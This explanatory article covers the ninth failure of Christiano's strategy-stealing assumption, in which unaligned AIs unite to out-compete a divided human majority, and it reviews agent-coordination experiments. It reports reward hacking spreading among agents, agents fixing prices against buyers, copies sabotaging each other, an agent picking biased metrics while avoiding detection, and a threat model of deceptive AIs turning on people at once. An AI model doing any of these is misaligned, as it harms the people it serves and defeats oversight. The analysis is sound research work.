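# Short-term unity and coordination: how united AIs could out-compete a divided human majority

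## The strategy-stealing assumption and its ninth failure

Short-term unity and coordination is one way humanity could lose influence over the long-run future to artificial intelligence (AI) while still holding most of the world's resources. Unaligned AIs pursue goals that their users and developers do not share. If several of them pooled their resources and acted as a single coalition, and people could not form coalitions that worked as well, the AIs might gain on the human majority despite being a small minority. The phrase comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, which lists it ninth among eleven ways an otherwise reassuring argument about AI could fail.

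Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation, to things that humans like. But the AIs might be better at turning resources into more resources, and then even a 1% share would grow. The hope therefore depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size has an analogous strategy that would gain the group about as much flexible influence.

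Flexible influence means resources and power whose use the holder can decide later. People need it because, unlike an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Under the assumption, this does not put them at a disadvantage while they acquire influence. An aligned AI, one that tries to do what the people it works for want, can run the same business as an unaligned one, and in Christiano's illustration the only difference is whose bank account the money goes into.

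*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) opens with the complaint that people refer to strategy-stealing offhandedly without defining it. The term comes from the theory of two-player games. In a symmetric game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy as if playing second. Both players would win, which is impossible. The word "stealing" can mislead because the first player has the same options as the second and doesn't need to watch an opponent and copy the moves.

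Christiano uses the word in that sense. In the comments under the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and persistent critic of the idea, asked how an aligned AI could copy a plan that it could not observe or understand. The answer was that it would instead use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find the plan. Wei Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a better name but remained doubtful, because a corrigible AI (one that lets its overseers correct it or shut it down) has no final goal of its own to guide its search for plans, as an unaligned AI does. Christiano replied that the assumption is exactly that good plans for a fixed goal can be translated into good plans for flexible influence, and that he was interested in how this could fail.

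### The theorem behind the 99%

The arithmetic comes from a result by Jessica Taylor, whom Christiano cites, about symmetric unit-sum games. In a unit-sum game, n players each choose an action from the same menu and receive a nonnegative share of a fixed prize, with the shares adding up to 1. The shares depend on everyone's actions and possibly on X, an unknown feature of the environment. The game is symmetric if swapping the players, along with their actions, merely swaps their shares, so a player's identity doesn't affect their share.

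A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over lists that contain one action for each member. The ninth failure depends on this definition.

Let k be a whole number greater than 1. By Taylor's second theorem, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players has a policy, given everybody else's policies, that yields at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever X turns out to be.

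The proof treats all the outsiders as one minority coalition of m members playing some policy π. The minority makes up at most 1/k of the players, so the majority can form k − 1 separate groups of m. Each of these groups draws its members' actions from π, independently of the other groups, while any leftover players do as they like. The game now contains k groups of the same size playing the same policy, so by symmetry they all have the same expected payoff. These k equal payoffs cannot add up to more than 1, so the minority's expected payoff is at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest.

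With 1,000 players, of whom 10 are AIs, k is 100. The 990 humans split into 99 groups of ten, and each group plays whatever policy the ten AIs play. Each of the 100 groups then expects 1% of the prize, so the humans together expect 99%.

That is only a proportional share, and in general no better guarantee is possible. A follow-up to the theorem showed that a majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game. Five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour pays 1, and those who picked the less common colour divide the money. A team of two picks one red and one blue. If the other three all pick blue, they lose 3 between them, and if they split two and one, they still lose a half. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game in which three-fifths of the players get exactly half of the prize. The theorem guarantees them that same half,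 so the bound is tight. The shortfall arises because the majority does not divide evenly into groups of the minority's size. It hardly matters when the majority is ahead by about 99 to 1. With 11 AIs and 989 humans, the humans are guaranteed 89/90, or 98.89%, and make up 98.9% of the players.

Other idealisations matter more. The majority has to know the minority's policy before it can copy it. An action also has to have the same effect whoever takes it, but in practice the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, a difficulty that Taylor acknowledged. The prize is also fixed, so players can't shrink it by fighting or enlarge it by trading.

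Taylor saw it as a strength of the proof that the majority never has to act as one body. A small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a strategy that required 990 people to share a secret plan would be implausible. The proof requires shared plans only within groups of ten. But the AIs' policy is a joint distribution over ten actions, so ten humans can play it only if they can coordinate their actions as tightly as the AIs do.

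A game that Taylor used for a different theorem can illustrate the cost of falling short. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible actions, and that the players who chose the most popular one divide the whole prize evenly. The ten AIs agree on an action at random. If every human group of ten does likewise, the 100 groups are on a par and the AIs expect 1%. Now let the 990 humans choose singly. On average about one of them lands on any given action, and ten almost never land on the same one, so the AIs' choice wins nearly every time. A short calculation gives the AIs around 92% of the prize. This is an artificial game which rewards crowding together and nothing else, and no economy works like it. Still, the humans in it have the same menu as the AIs and ninety-nine times the numbers, and they lose because they cannot agree in tens. (If all 990 had agreed on one action they would have taken practically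 everything. Christiano makes a similar point about the real world, where a large human coalition could simply stop a minority instead of copying it.)

### How the ninth failure works

The ninth failure is that human groups may not be able to coordinate internally as well as the AIs can. Christiano's two-paragraph argument has several premises that a reader could accept or reject separately.

The argument begins with the observation that some actors' long-run goals may be easier than others' to put into words, formalize and reason about. Maximizing the number of paperclips in the universe is easy to write down, and one can compare two futures by counting the paperclips in each. A typical person's wishes for the distant future are harder to specify, and that person might be unable to rank two futures even after a long description of both. The argument does not require explicit values to be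 better or more common.

The next premise is that AIs are especially likely, relative to humans, to have explicit values. Christiano offers this as a conjecture about future AIs and doesn't argue for it in the post. This part of the argument wouldn't apply to an AI whose goals were as hard to state as a person's. The argument that AIs could coordinate easily comes largely from Wei Dai.

Explicit values make cooperation easier. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples can agree on a formula, say six parts paperclips to four parts staples, and hand everything they own to a single agent built to pursue it. This is called value merging. If both can trust the new agent to follow the formula, they have little left to quarrel over, because they have already agreed on what the resources are for.

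People who want flexible influence cannot do the same, because they do not yet know what they would be compromising between. They can still start a joint venture, but it will produce resources that nobody has assigned to a purpose, so the partners will need what Christiano calls a governance mechanism. Somebody has to hold the proceeds, and the partners need rules about who may spend them and what happens when one partner wants to leave. Making, monitoring and enforcing these rules uses up part of what the group gains by cooperating, and that loss is its coordination cost. The strategy-stealing assumption treats flexibility as if it involved no such loss.

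The conclusion follows if unity gives a large enough advantage. The AIs form a coalition that uses its 1% of resources very efficiently, and the humans "cannot form 99 other coalitions to compete". The number 99 is from Taylor's proof. A single excellent human coalition would match the AIs with its own 1%, but would leave the other 98% to less efficient groups. Christiano also slips from "an unaligned AI" that controls 1% of resources to "the unaligned AIs" that form a coalition. This is harmless because a single AI with one goal is the limiting case of a united group, with no partners to bargain with.

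Solving the alignment problem would not remove the difficulty. Even if each person had an AI adviser as capable as the unaligned AIs, the partners in a human venture would still have to agree on how to govern what the advisers earned for them. Greater numbers would not be enough either. Earlier in the post, Christiano considers the strategy of working preferentially with people who share one's values, and he concludes that others can copy it as long as their own values are just as common. In the ninth failure, human values may be far more common than the AIs' values, but a human alliance still takes more effort to run.

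Christiano does not define "short-term", but it seems to mean the period in which the parties are still gathering influence, before they decide what to do with it. This fits his expectation that groups with diverse preferences will eventually approach efficient outcomes, since otherwise there would be some change that every member preferred. That would make poor human coordination temporary. It also fits his treatment of the later decision about what to do with the universe under a separate heading. If so, the handicap applies only during that period, but its effects could last longer, because others may end up with the influence that humans fail to gather.

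### Its neighbours on the list

Three other items in Christiano's list also involve groups or conflict, and it is easy to run them together with this one.

In value-sensitive bargaining, the seventh item, a minority gains by making threats. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the X-agents can't copy this because they would be threatening to destroy what they already mostly own. One Y-agent with the right weapon could destroy the world alone. Even perfect unity among the X-agents would not remove the threat. In the ninth failure, a united AI coalition wins by being more productive, without threatening anyone, and perfect unity among the majority would completely fix the problem.

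The eighth item, recklessness, concerns agents that do not care whether the world survives and can therefore use productive but dangerous methods that cautious agents avoid. A reckless agent has this advantage whether or not it has allies. Christiano thought this was a fairly small problem, arguing that someone trying to kill everybody is more likely to succeed than a reckless agent is to do it by accident.

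The third item, institutions that further their own agendas, is the most similar to the ninth. If large groups of people work much better when they chase measurable targets, then society may end up optimising something like those targets, whatever its members care about. Here too, some aims are easier to organise around than others. But the AI coalition of the ninth failure does what its members want, while such an institution serves no one in particular. Christiano thought institutions were weak compared with the people in them. On his account, a company of 10,000 gets most of its strength from its alliance with employees and shareholders, and most of its influence goes into their wages and dividends. The two problems could still make each other worse. A human group that built a powerful institution to match a united rival would have more reason to worry about whose agenda that institution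 came to follow.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the list by three causes: some goals are intrinsically easier to pursue, Taylor's theorem needs zero-sum games and the real world is not zero-sum, and people want things besides long-run influence. He put threats and recklessness under the second cause and the ninth failure under the first, next to alignment and institutions, as "It's easier to coordinate around simpler goals." The regrouping is useful because it shows that the ninth failure could occur even in a perfectly zero-sum contest, since the problem is an asymmetry between a group of AIs and a group of humans of equal size. It also defines the failure without mentioning AI. "Simpler" is perhaps not quite the right word, however, because a goal that ran to a thousand pages of formulas might still be easy to bargain over for two agents who could both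 read it.

### How seriously Christiano and his readers took it

Christiano wrote that two things limit how serious the problem can be: how much efficiency a large coalition gains, and how good the governance mechanisms are for people who want flexible influence. He thought tolerable mechanisms, such as lotteries and votes, already existed, and he did not expect a big problem. He acknowledged that the problem could in theory arise without AI, if a large group of people with shared explicit values coordinated better than everyone else, but he thought this was unlikely to become a major force in the world. He credited Wei Dai with describing and emphasising the failure.

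Wei Dai was less sure of the verdict. Christiano expected diverse groups to reach efficient outcomes eventually, and Wei Dai objected that this amounts to saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could be hard. Wei Dai added that the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard would count against the proposed remedies. Wei Dai did not adopt the pessimistic view outright, but was uncertain whether coordination is easy, hard or somewhere in between.

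Christiano concluded that the assumption as a whole "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then thinks about the ways it might fail. *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 Review*, a set of questions about notable posts on the forum LessWrong, included one on the probability that the assumption is such an approximation. Twenty-three readers answered under their usernames, and most disagreed with Christiano. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four were above 50%. The readers were volunteers, and the questions were presented as polls, not as full forecasting questions. The poll does not measure views on the ninth failure. A reader who answered 20% may have been thinking only of alignment, which Christiano considered the most likely point of failure, and may have had no view on whether AIs would be better than people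 at forming coalitions.

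## Would AIs coordinate better than people?

The ninth failure requires AIs to form coalitions more easily than people do. People who expect this give three reasons and often don't distinguish between them. AIs might share the same goals from the start, as copies of one model might. AIs with different goals might merge their values into a compromise. Or AIs might be better at enforcing ordinary deals, for example by showing one another their code. Christiano's argument includes only the merging mechanism. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others, because copies of a model can make the same choice without merging their values, and rivals can keep a bargain while still having opposing goals.

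### Merging instead of trading

The idea of merging predates Christiano's post. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list, begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise because the people who run a company have aims of their own.

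Two AIs, A and B, have the same options. Suppose each has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI prefers. When they merge, they agree on a weighted sum of their utility functions, U = w·U(A) + (1 − w)·U(B), where w is A's weight and 1 − w is B's. They then transfer all their information and physical assets to a new AI built to maximise U.

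Dai expected this to take few resources because the new AI has no aims beyond the formula, so it avoids the agency costs that a merged company always has. The partners need to check the design only once, while they are building it, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. After the transfer they have no contract to monitor, since neither still owns anything it could use to break one. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue the common formula, with a trusted third party verifying the change. That process could stop with two groups left, because they would have no third party to verify the final change.

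Choosing the weights is hard. In the paperclip and staple example, the AIs had weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each values one of its own items at 1, and a tonne of steel makes equal numbers of either, the joint agent scores 0.6 for every paperclip and 0.4 for every staple, so it never makes a staple. With equal weights it is indifferent, and the partners need a tie-breaker. They could accept a weighted sum before they know which product will take fewer resources to make, but then one of them gets nothing in some futures. They could also pick a formula in which each extra paperclip counts for less than the last. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has analysed the case where partners have different beliefs. Each will want to bet part of its share on its own predictions, and the compromise then shifts in favour of whichever predicts better. The AIs could still merge, and they would then have no need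 to enforce a deal, but they would first have to agree on one.

### Deals that nobody can enforce

Dai later separated these two problems with an example about war, in reply to the suggestion that countries fight only when they disagree about who would win. Suppose countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the ten faces. Each country would face the same odds as in a war and save $1 trillion.

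The bargaining here is trivial because the die has the same odds as the war. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will go to war anyway after losing the roll. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 from the die plus 0.1 × 0.9 from the war that follows if B wins the roll, or 0.99 in total, so B should refuse to play. Paying B to surrender does not work either, since A could seize the payment after taking over. Merging would avoid this problem if both sides could hand over their entire armies to a joint agent.

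How much AIs would gain from better enforcement depends on whether people usually fail to cooperate because they can't reach agreements or because they can't enforce them. Dai thought the problem was mostly enforcement. Large companies suffer from shirking, infighting and red tape because no one can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics chase publications partly because a promise to reward papers is easier to enforce than a promise to reward important work. Better enforcement would help less with bargaining failures, such as two children fighting over a toy.

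### Objections to easy coordination

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. Even if such a model behaves as though it were maximising something, its goals may be spread through the network in a form that nobody can write down, which would leave the partners with nothing to put into the formula. Dai replied that the partners could instead isolate the part of each network that encodes its goals and optimise for a weighted average of the two parts' outputs, although they would probably need to understand the contents to set the weights. If some AIs' goals were too entangled to isolate, Dai expected competition to favour nearly as intelligent AIs that could merge because their goals were separable.

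This reply partly concedes the objection. It is a prediction about which AIs will eventually win, and it depends on coordination being very valuable. One sceptic compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, and the comparison holds as long as nobody, human or AI, can infer a network's goals from its internals. Dai also had a more general argument that does not depend on utility functions. Designers can search a much larger space of possible minds than biological evolution could, and some of those minds should be far better at coordination than people are. A critic answered that in nature free riders, which benefit from cooperation without contributing to it, often do better than cooperators. Dai had in mind cooperation with a mechanism to make it mutual, but the two sides disagree about whether AIs will have one.

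There are also reasons to think AIs would be worse than people at keeping deals. Software that can copy itself anywhere in the world can break an agreement and disappear, while a person's body makes it hard to hide from the government or act anonymously. AIs may also differ from one another in their goals and ways of thinking more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Merging into a joint agent answers part of this objection. A partner can keep a secret copy of itself but not of a factory or a power station, so the joint agent can check whether it has received the assets that matter most, though knowledge and passwords are easier to hold back.

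The economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared values would be enough, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Dai found this puzzling, because most real-world difficulties with coordination seemed to come from differences in values. But agents with the same values still need to know that their values match and that the others are willing to cooperate.

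Copies of one model may also have less in common than they appear to. Two identical AIs that each want money in their own account have conflicting interests, even though their goals are worded the same way. Different experiences can also divide copies. According to tbreak, a technology news site, Google DeepMind researchers set 100 agents running the same model to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a hole in the proof checker, fake solutions spread through the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Another group of agents audited the fakes, boycotted the task and filed complaints, without any human alerting them.

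If the AIs do have different goals, and several deals are fair, superhuman skill may not be enough for them to settle on one. Stefan Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two friends who would rather go to any concert together than go alone. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The Stravinsky concert gives the larger total benefit and the Bach concert the more equal one, so an agent that maximises the total and an agent that cares about equality will reasonably insist on different concerts. Agents may also start with different beliefs about whether a threat is a bluff. They could try to agree on a rule for settling such disputes, but every rule favours somebody, so choosing the rule is another bargaining problem of the same kind.

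Torges allows that many advanced AIs might reason their way to a rule they could all accept, but sees no guarantee that their training will produce this habit. The risk that it won't is greatest when developers train their systems separately. Copies of one model are therefore better placed to coordinate than a mixed group. The risk is most serious for value merging, which is supposed to unite AIs with different goals.

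The researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans, but argues that this ability will grow gradually. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, and he thinks a growing concentration of AI power will be visible early enough for people to pull back. One reply was that gradual progress can still end with AIs that act as a single agent. The ninth failure does not require that much unity, since a group with a moderate lead in efficiency could still gain ground. Its growth might not look alarming either, because a coalition that wins by being more productive might look like a well-run business.

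### Matching and copying

No experiment has tested whether advanced AIs would merge their values. But several teams have studied groups of large language model agents, and in some of their most striking results, the agents match or copy one another without pursuing a shared goal.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied matching, in which players try to give the same answer without communicating. For example, two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 often succeed by choosing one that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The researchers gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 questions per city. They asked each model every question 90 times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and measured how often two randomly chosen players would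 give the same answer.

The models in the main analysis matched one another more often than people did when told just to pick an answer. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to guess another player's choice or coordinate with that player. Under those instructions, the models stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Longer reasoning did not help. One model often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. The models matched or beat people when asked for the most culturally relevant answer. Their advantage therefore seems to come more from their similarity to one another than from skill at working out what a partner will do.

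*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* had published by August 2026, examined how AI agents choose between two meaningless options when they can see one another's choices. Each agent started with one of the options at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)], where m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second option, to 1, when everyone holds the first. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. In a 60–40 split, an agent with β = 1 joins the majority about 60% of the time, which leaves the split as it was. With β = 3, it does so about 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

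For most models, β fell as the group got larger, so each had a size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group in the study. De Marzo and colleagues compared these figures with the roughly 150 to 300 people in the largest informal human groups. But that human limit concerns lasting relationships, and no humans took the test. A thousand people shown a running tally might also drift towards the majority. A reanalysis, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), attributes the limit on group size to how well models can tell how large a majority is, although De Marzo and colleagues found little difference between models in simple counting.

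This agreement was imitation by agents that had no memory, no reward for agreeing and nothing to do once they agreed. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Consensus is also harder when the agents have different goals. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that open models mostly failed to agree unless they could communicate with the whole group, and that talking only to their neighbours usually did not help.

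Bad behaviour can spread by imitation too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

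No agent in these teams needed any other agent to cheat, and each was trying to pass its own test. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A coalition with a purpose would presumably have kept pursuing that purpose in the next task. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson likewise judges correlated failures among AI agents less risky than coordinated scheming, though still underestimated.

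Similarity hurts coordination when agents need to do different things. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided, without communicating, whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Across 43 runs, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Three agents sharing one unit would have overloaded the system in only 25.9% of rounds if each had requested it at random a third of the time.

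Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not fully control the comparison between larger and smaller models. The scoring also gave an agent a point for staying away from an overloaded system, so with three agents and one unit, the group scored the same whether one or two agents made requests. Selfish players who randomised in that game would each make a request half the time and overload the system in half the rounds. The smaller models' record is therefore close to what ordinary self-interest would produce, and it is little evidence of how well agents would do if they shared a goal and could talk.

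### Working towards a common goal

The closest evidence on joint work comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one experiment, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens. The agents who shared a forum built tools and specialised, but about half of the flaws they found lay outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within the assigned areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

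That task suits a team, since one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents did much worse when Anthropic gave them 12 hours to build a computer game together. The games were bad whether the agents organised themselves, filled set roles or took orders from a chief executive. Older models made conflicting changes and then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted.

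Agents also had difficulty pooling information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents some shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice, and gave each agent private facts that were needed to find the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had a common task and still fell well short of a single agent, which supports Hanson's point about shared values.

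Agents with separate interests sometimes did better at finding common ground. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each sought its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still used a public list to match prices to the penny. This is a coalition in a limited sense, because the sellers gained together at the buyers' expense. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner but both lose if both betray, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

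The closest thing to a test of value merging was a conflict that Anthropic set up between three copies of the same model. Each was told to rewrite a program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Over 120 episodes for each model, 98% of the conflicts between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce, while most of those between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended. But agents running the more capable models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

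In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the program in each programming language and let the best performer take over the whole project. The losers then gave up their original instructions and handed the project over. As in a merger, agents with incompatible goals followed a common rule to decide how to use everything they were fighting over. They also ran into the problem that Torges describes. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason.

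The losers in the contest kept their word though nobody could force them to, which A could not promise B in Dai's example. But they were giving up an assignment Anthropic had given them only a few hours earlier, and an AI with lasting goals of its own might not yield so easily. All three were also copies of one model, so they had the advantage that Torges expects separately trained systems to lack. Anthropic did not put human programmers through the same conflict, and a human team might have started by asking its boss which language to use.

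## What unity is worth, and in which scenarios it matters

If AIs do turn out to be better than people at forming coalitions, what people lose will depend on how much a coalition gains by acting as one. Christiano's limit on the problem is that the harm cannot exceed the efficiency gain of a large coalition. For example, suppose AIs start with a 1% share, and unity multiplies what they get from their resources by g while nobody else gains anything. Their share then rises to g/(g + 99). Doubling their efficiency would give them about 2% of the total, and they would need a 99-fold gain to reach half.

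Mergers between human companies do not bring gains of that size, but human companies may be a poor guide to what AIs could do.

### Why companies stop growing

Dai made this case in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), a short forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Larger companies have an advantage in many industries. Designing a car costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, and a telephone network becomes more useful as more people join it. Mergers can also reduce waste. When a steel monopoly sells to a car monopoly, each adds a markup, and fewer people buy cars than if a single firm supplied itself with steel at cost.

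Companies nevertheless stop growing at some point. Dai attributes this to coordination costs rising faster than the number of people. As a rough illustration, ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair needed the same effort to stay coordinated, a company of a hundred would need 110 times as much effort as a company of ten.

If AIs that were all loyal to the chief executive did the work, no employee would hide bad news or seek promotion at the company's expense, and nobody would need auditors to check on the staff. Dai concluded that almost all the internal costs of differing values would disappear, and that such companies could grow much bigger. Judging by output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy.

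United AIs would still face coordination costs that don't come from conflicting interests. The identical agents in Anthropic's experiments shared a task and had no rival interests, yet they built bad games and often failed to pool what they knew. More capable models may do better.

This route to unity, unlike value merging, works even if nobody can write down the AIs' goals. The AIs could be corrigible assistants that do whatever one person asks. People can therefore use this route too, and a human group with loyal AIs could match the efficiency of an unaligned coalition. But the AIs have to be loyal to somebody in particular. Dai thought some countries might nationalise all their productive resources, place them under one AGI that answers to a supreme leader or a small group, and out-compete countries that refused to do the same. Humanity could keep its 99% in such a world, though most humans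 would have no say in its use.

### A toy game

A made-up game can separate the effect of scale from the effect of unequal unity. Ten AIs and 990 humans, all with equal resources, compete for a prize. A united group of n players produces n to the power 1.5, so ten players produce about 31.6 together but only 10 separately. Each group's share of the prize equals its share of total output. The ten AIs always act as a united group.

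| How the 990 humans organise | The AIs' share |
|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | 3.1% |
| 198 groups of five | 1.4% |
| 99 groups of ten, each losing a fifth of its output to coordination costs | 1.2% |
| 99 groups of ten, with no such loss | 1% |
| One group of 990 | 0.1% |

Humans can keep their share without uniting completely. As in Taylor's theorem, it is enough to match the AIs in groups of ten. Even poorly coordinated groups of ten recover most of what people would lose by acting alone.

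Stronger returns to scale make unity matter more, but the pattern stays the same. If output grew with the square of a group's size, ten united AIs would get 9.2% of the total against 990 separate humans, but only 1% against 99 human groups of ten and about 0.01% against a single human group. The danger therefore comes from AIs being better able to unite than people are. Where people can unite as easily as AIs, returns to scale favour the larger side, which in Christiano's example is the humans.

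### An advantage that compounds

In this game, a coalition benefits from unity only once. A real coalition that wasted less on audits and quarrels could invest what it saved each year in growing faster. Christiano's limit is then much less reassuring, because small yearly gains can compound into a very large one.

Suppose the AIs start with 1% of all resources, and their resources grow faster than everyone else's by d a year, with continuous compounding. The ratio of AI to human resources rises from 1/99 to 1 in ln(99)/d years, where ln(99) is about 4.6. The AIs own half of everything after about 92 years if their lead is five percentage points, or 23 years if it is 20 points.

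The size of the lead that unity could bring depends partly on how fast the whole economy is growing. If unity made the AIs' resources grow a tenth faster than other people's, their lead in an economy that doubles every twenty years would be about a third of a percentage point, and they would take some 1,300 years to reach half of all resources. In an economy that doubles every year, the same proportional advantage would be seven points, and they would take 66 years. The lead also has to last, and if Christiano is right that diverse groups eventually learn to reach efficient outcomes, people might catch up long before the AIs reach half.

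Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum later discussed whether economies of scale could concentrate power by themselves. One thought that an article on the concentration of power had left out Dai's argument, which the commenter considered the most important one about economic dominance. The article's author was unsure that the argument worked, because a mixture of specialised AIs might outperform copies of one system, which could be less inventive and would share the same weaknesses. The author also thought that scale would let one country dominate only if its AI were much more capable than everyone else's, since countries with similar AIs could all reorganise in the same way.

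The toy game suggests that a lead in size could sometimes replace a lead in capability. Suppose two countries have identical AI and are equally united, but one has 60% of the resources and the other 40%. The larger country produces 65% of the output. If each country's share of output became its share of resources in the next round, the larger one would have 96% after five rounds. This assumes that returns to scale never run out. The author's points about inventiveness and shared weaknesses give some reason to doubt that. In this case, some people would be gaining on others, rather than unaligned AIs gaining on humanity.

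### If the AIs are all alike

The ninth failure also requires unaligned AIs to be competing with people who have aligned AIs of similar ability. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that this mixture is unlikely. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so he expected most organisations to use copies of an existing system. The few that build their own would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers would also use the first advanced AIs to help build later ones, which would probably be about as well aligned as their predecessors.

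If Hubinger is right that the AIs in use at any time will be either nearly all aligned or nearly all unaligned, the ninth failure makes no difference. If nearly all are aligned, there is no hostile coalition to match. If nearly all are unaligned, people have no trustworthy AI to help them match one, and their 99% of resources gives them little protection.

Unity still matters in the second case because it lets AIs choose when to act, even if they are no more productive than anyone else. Hubinger expected AIs that share most of their design to coordinate very easily. If they were deceptive, they could all behave well until the best moment and then turn on people at once. A lone deceptive AI might have to act early, before another AI acted or its developers replaced it. With coordination, people would lose the warning that an early, failed attempt would give.

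Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that the AIs would probably use similar algorithms. But he objected that developers would fine-tune them (train them further) on very different data for different tasks, and he thought alignment would depend heavily on this stage. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying goals alone. Shah did expect AIs to be similarly aligned, but only because people would work to make them so. That doesn't support the idea that AIs that went wrong would all have the same wrong goals. Shah added that humans are also built very similarly and still fail to cooperate, and that some deceptive AIs would be too incompetent to hide what they were doing.

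In Vaid's experiments, one model reported the cheating that most agents copied. This is a little evidence for Shah's view, because it shows that models available at the same time can respond differently to the same temptation, though it is not much evidence about their long-run goals.

### Many AIs with different goals

If AIs differ, the future may be multipolar, with many powerful AIs and no single ruler. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers this more likely than a unipolar outcome, partly because intelligence has diminishing returns and competitors are closely matched.

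The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, that people would be safer if many superintelligences survived than if one defeated all the others. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If only one survives, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be aligned and can speak up for humanity. These might be enough to protect people by themselves, or they might join a larger alliance, as small countries do.

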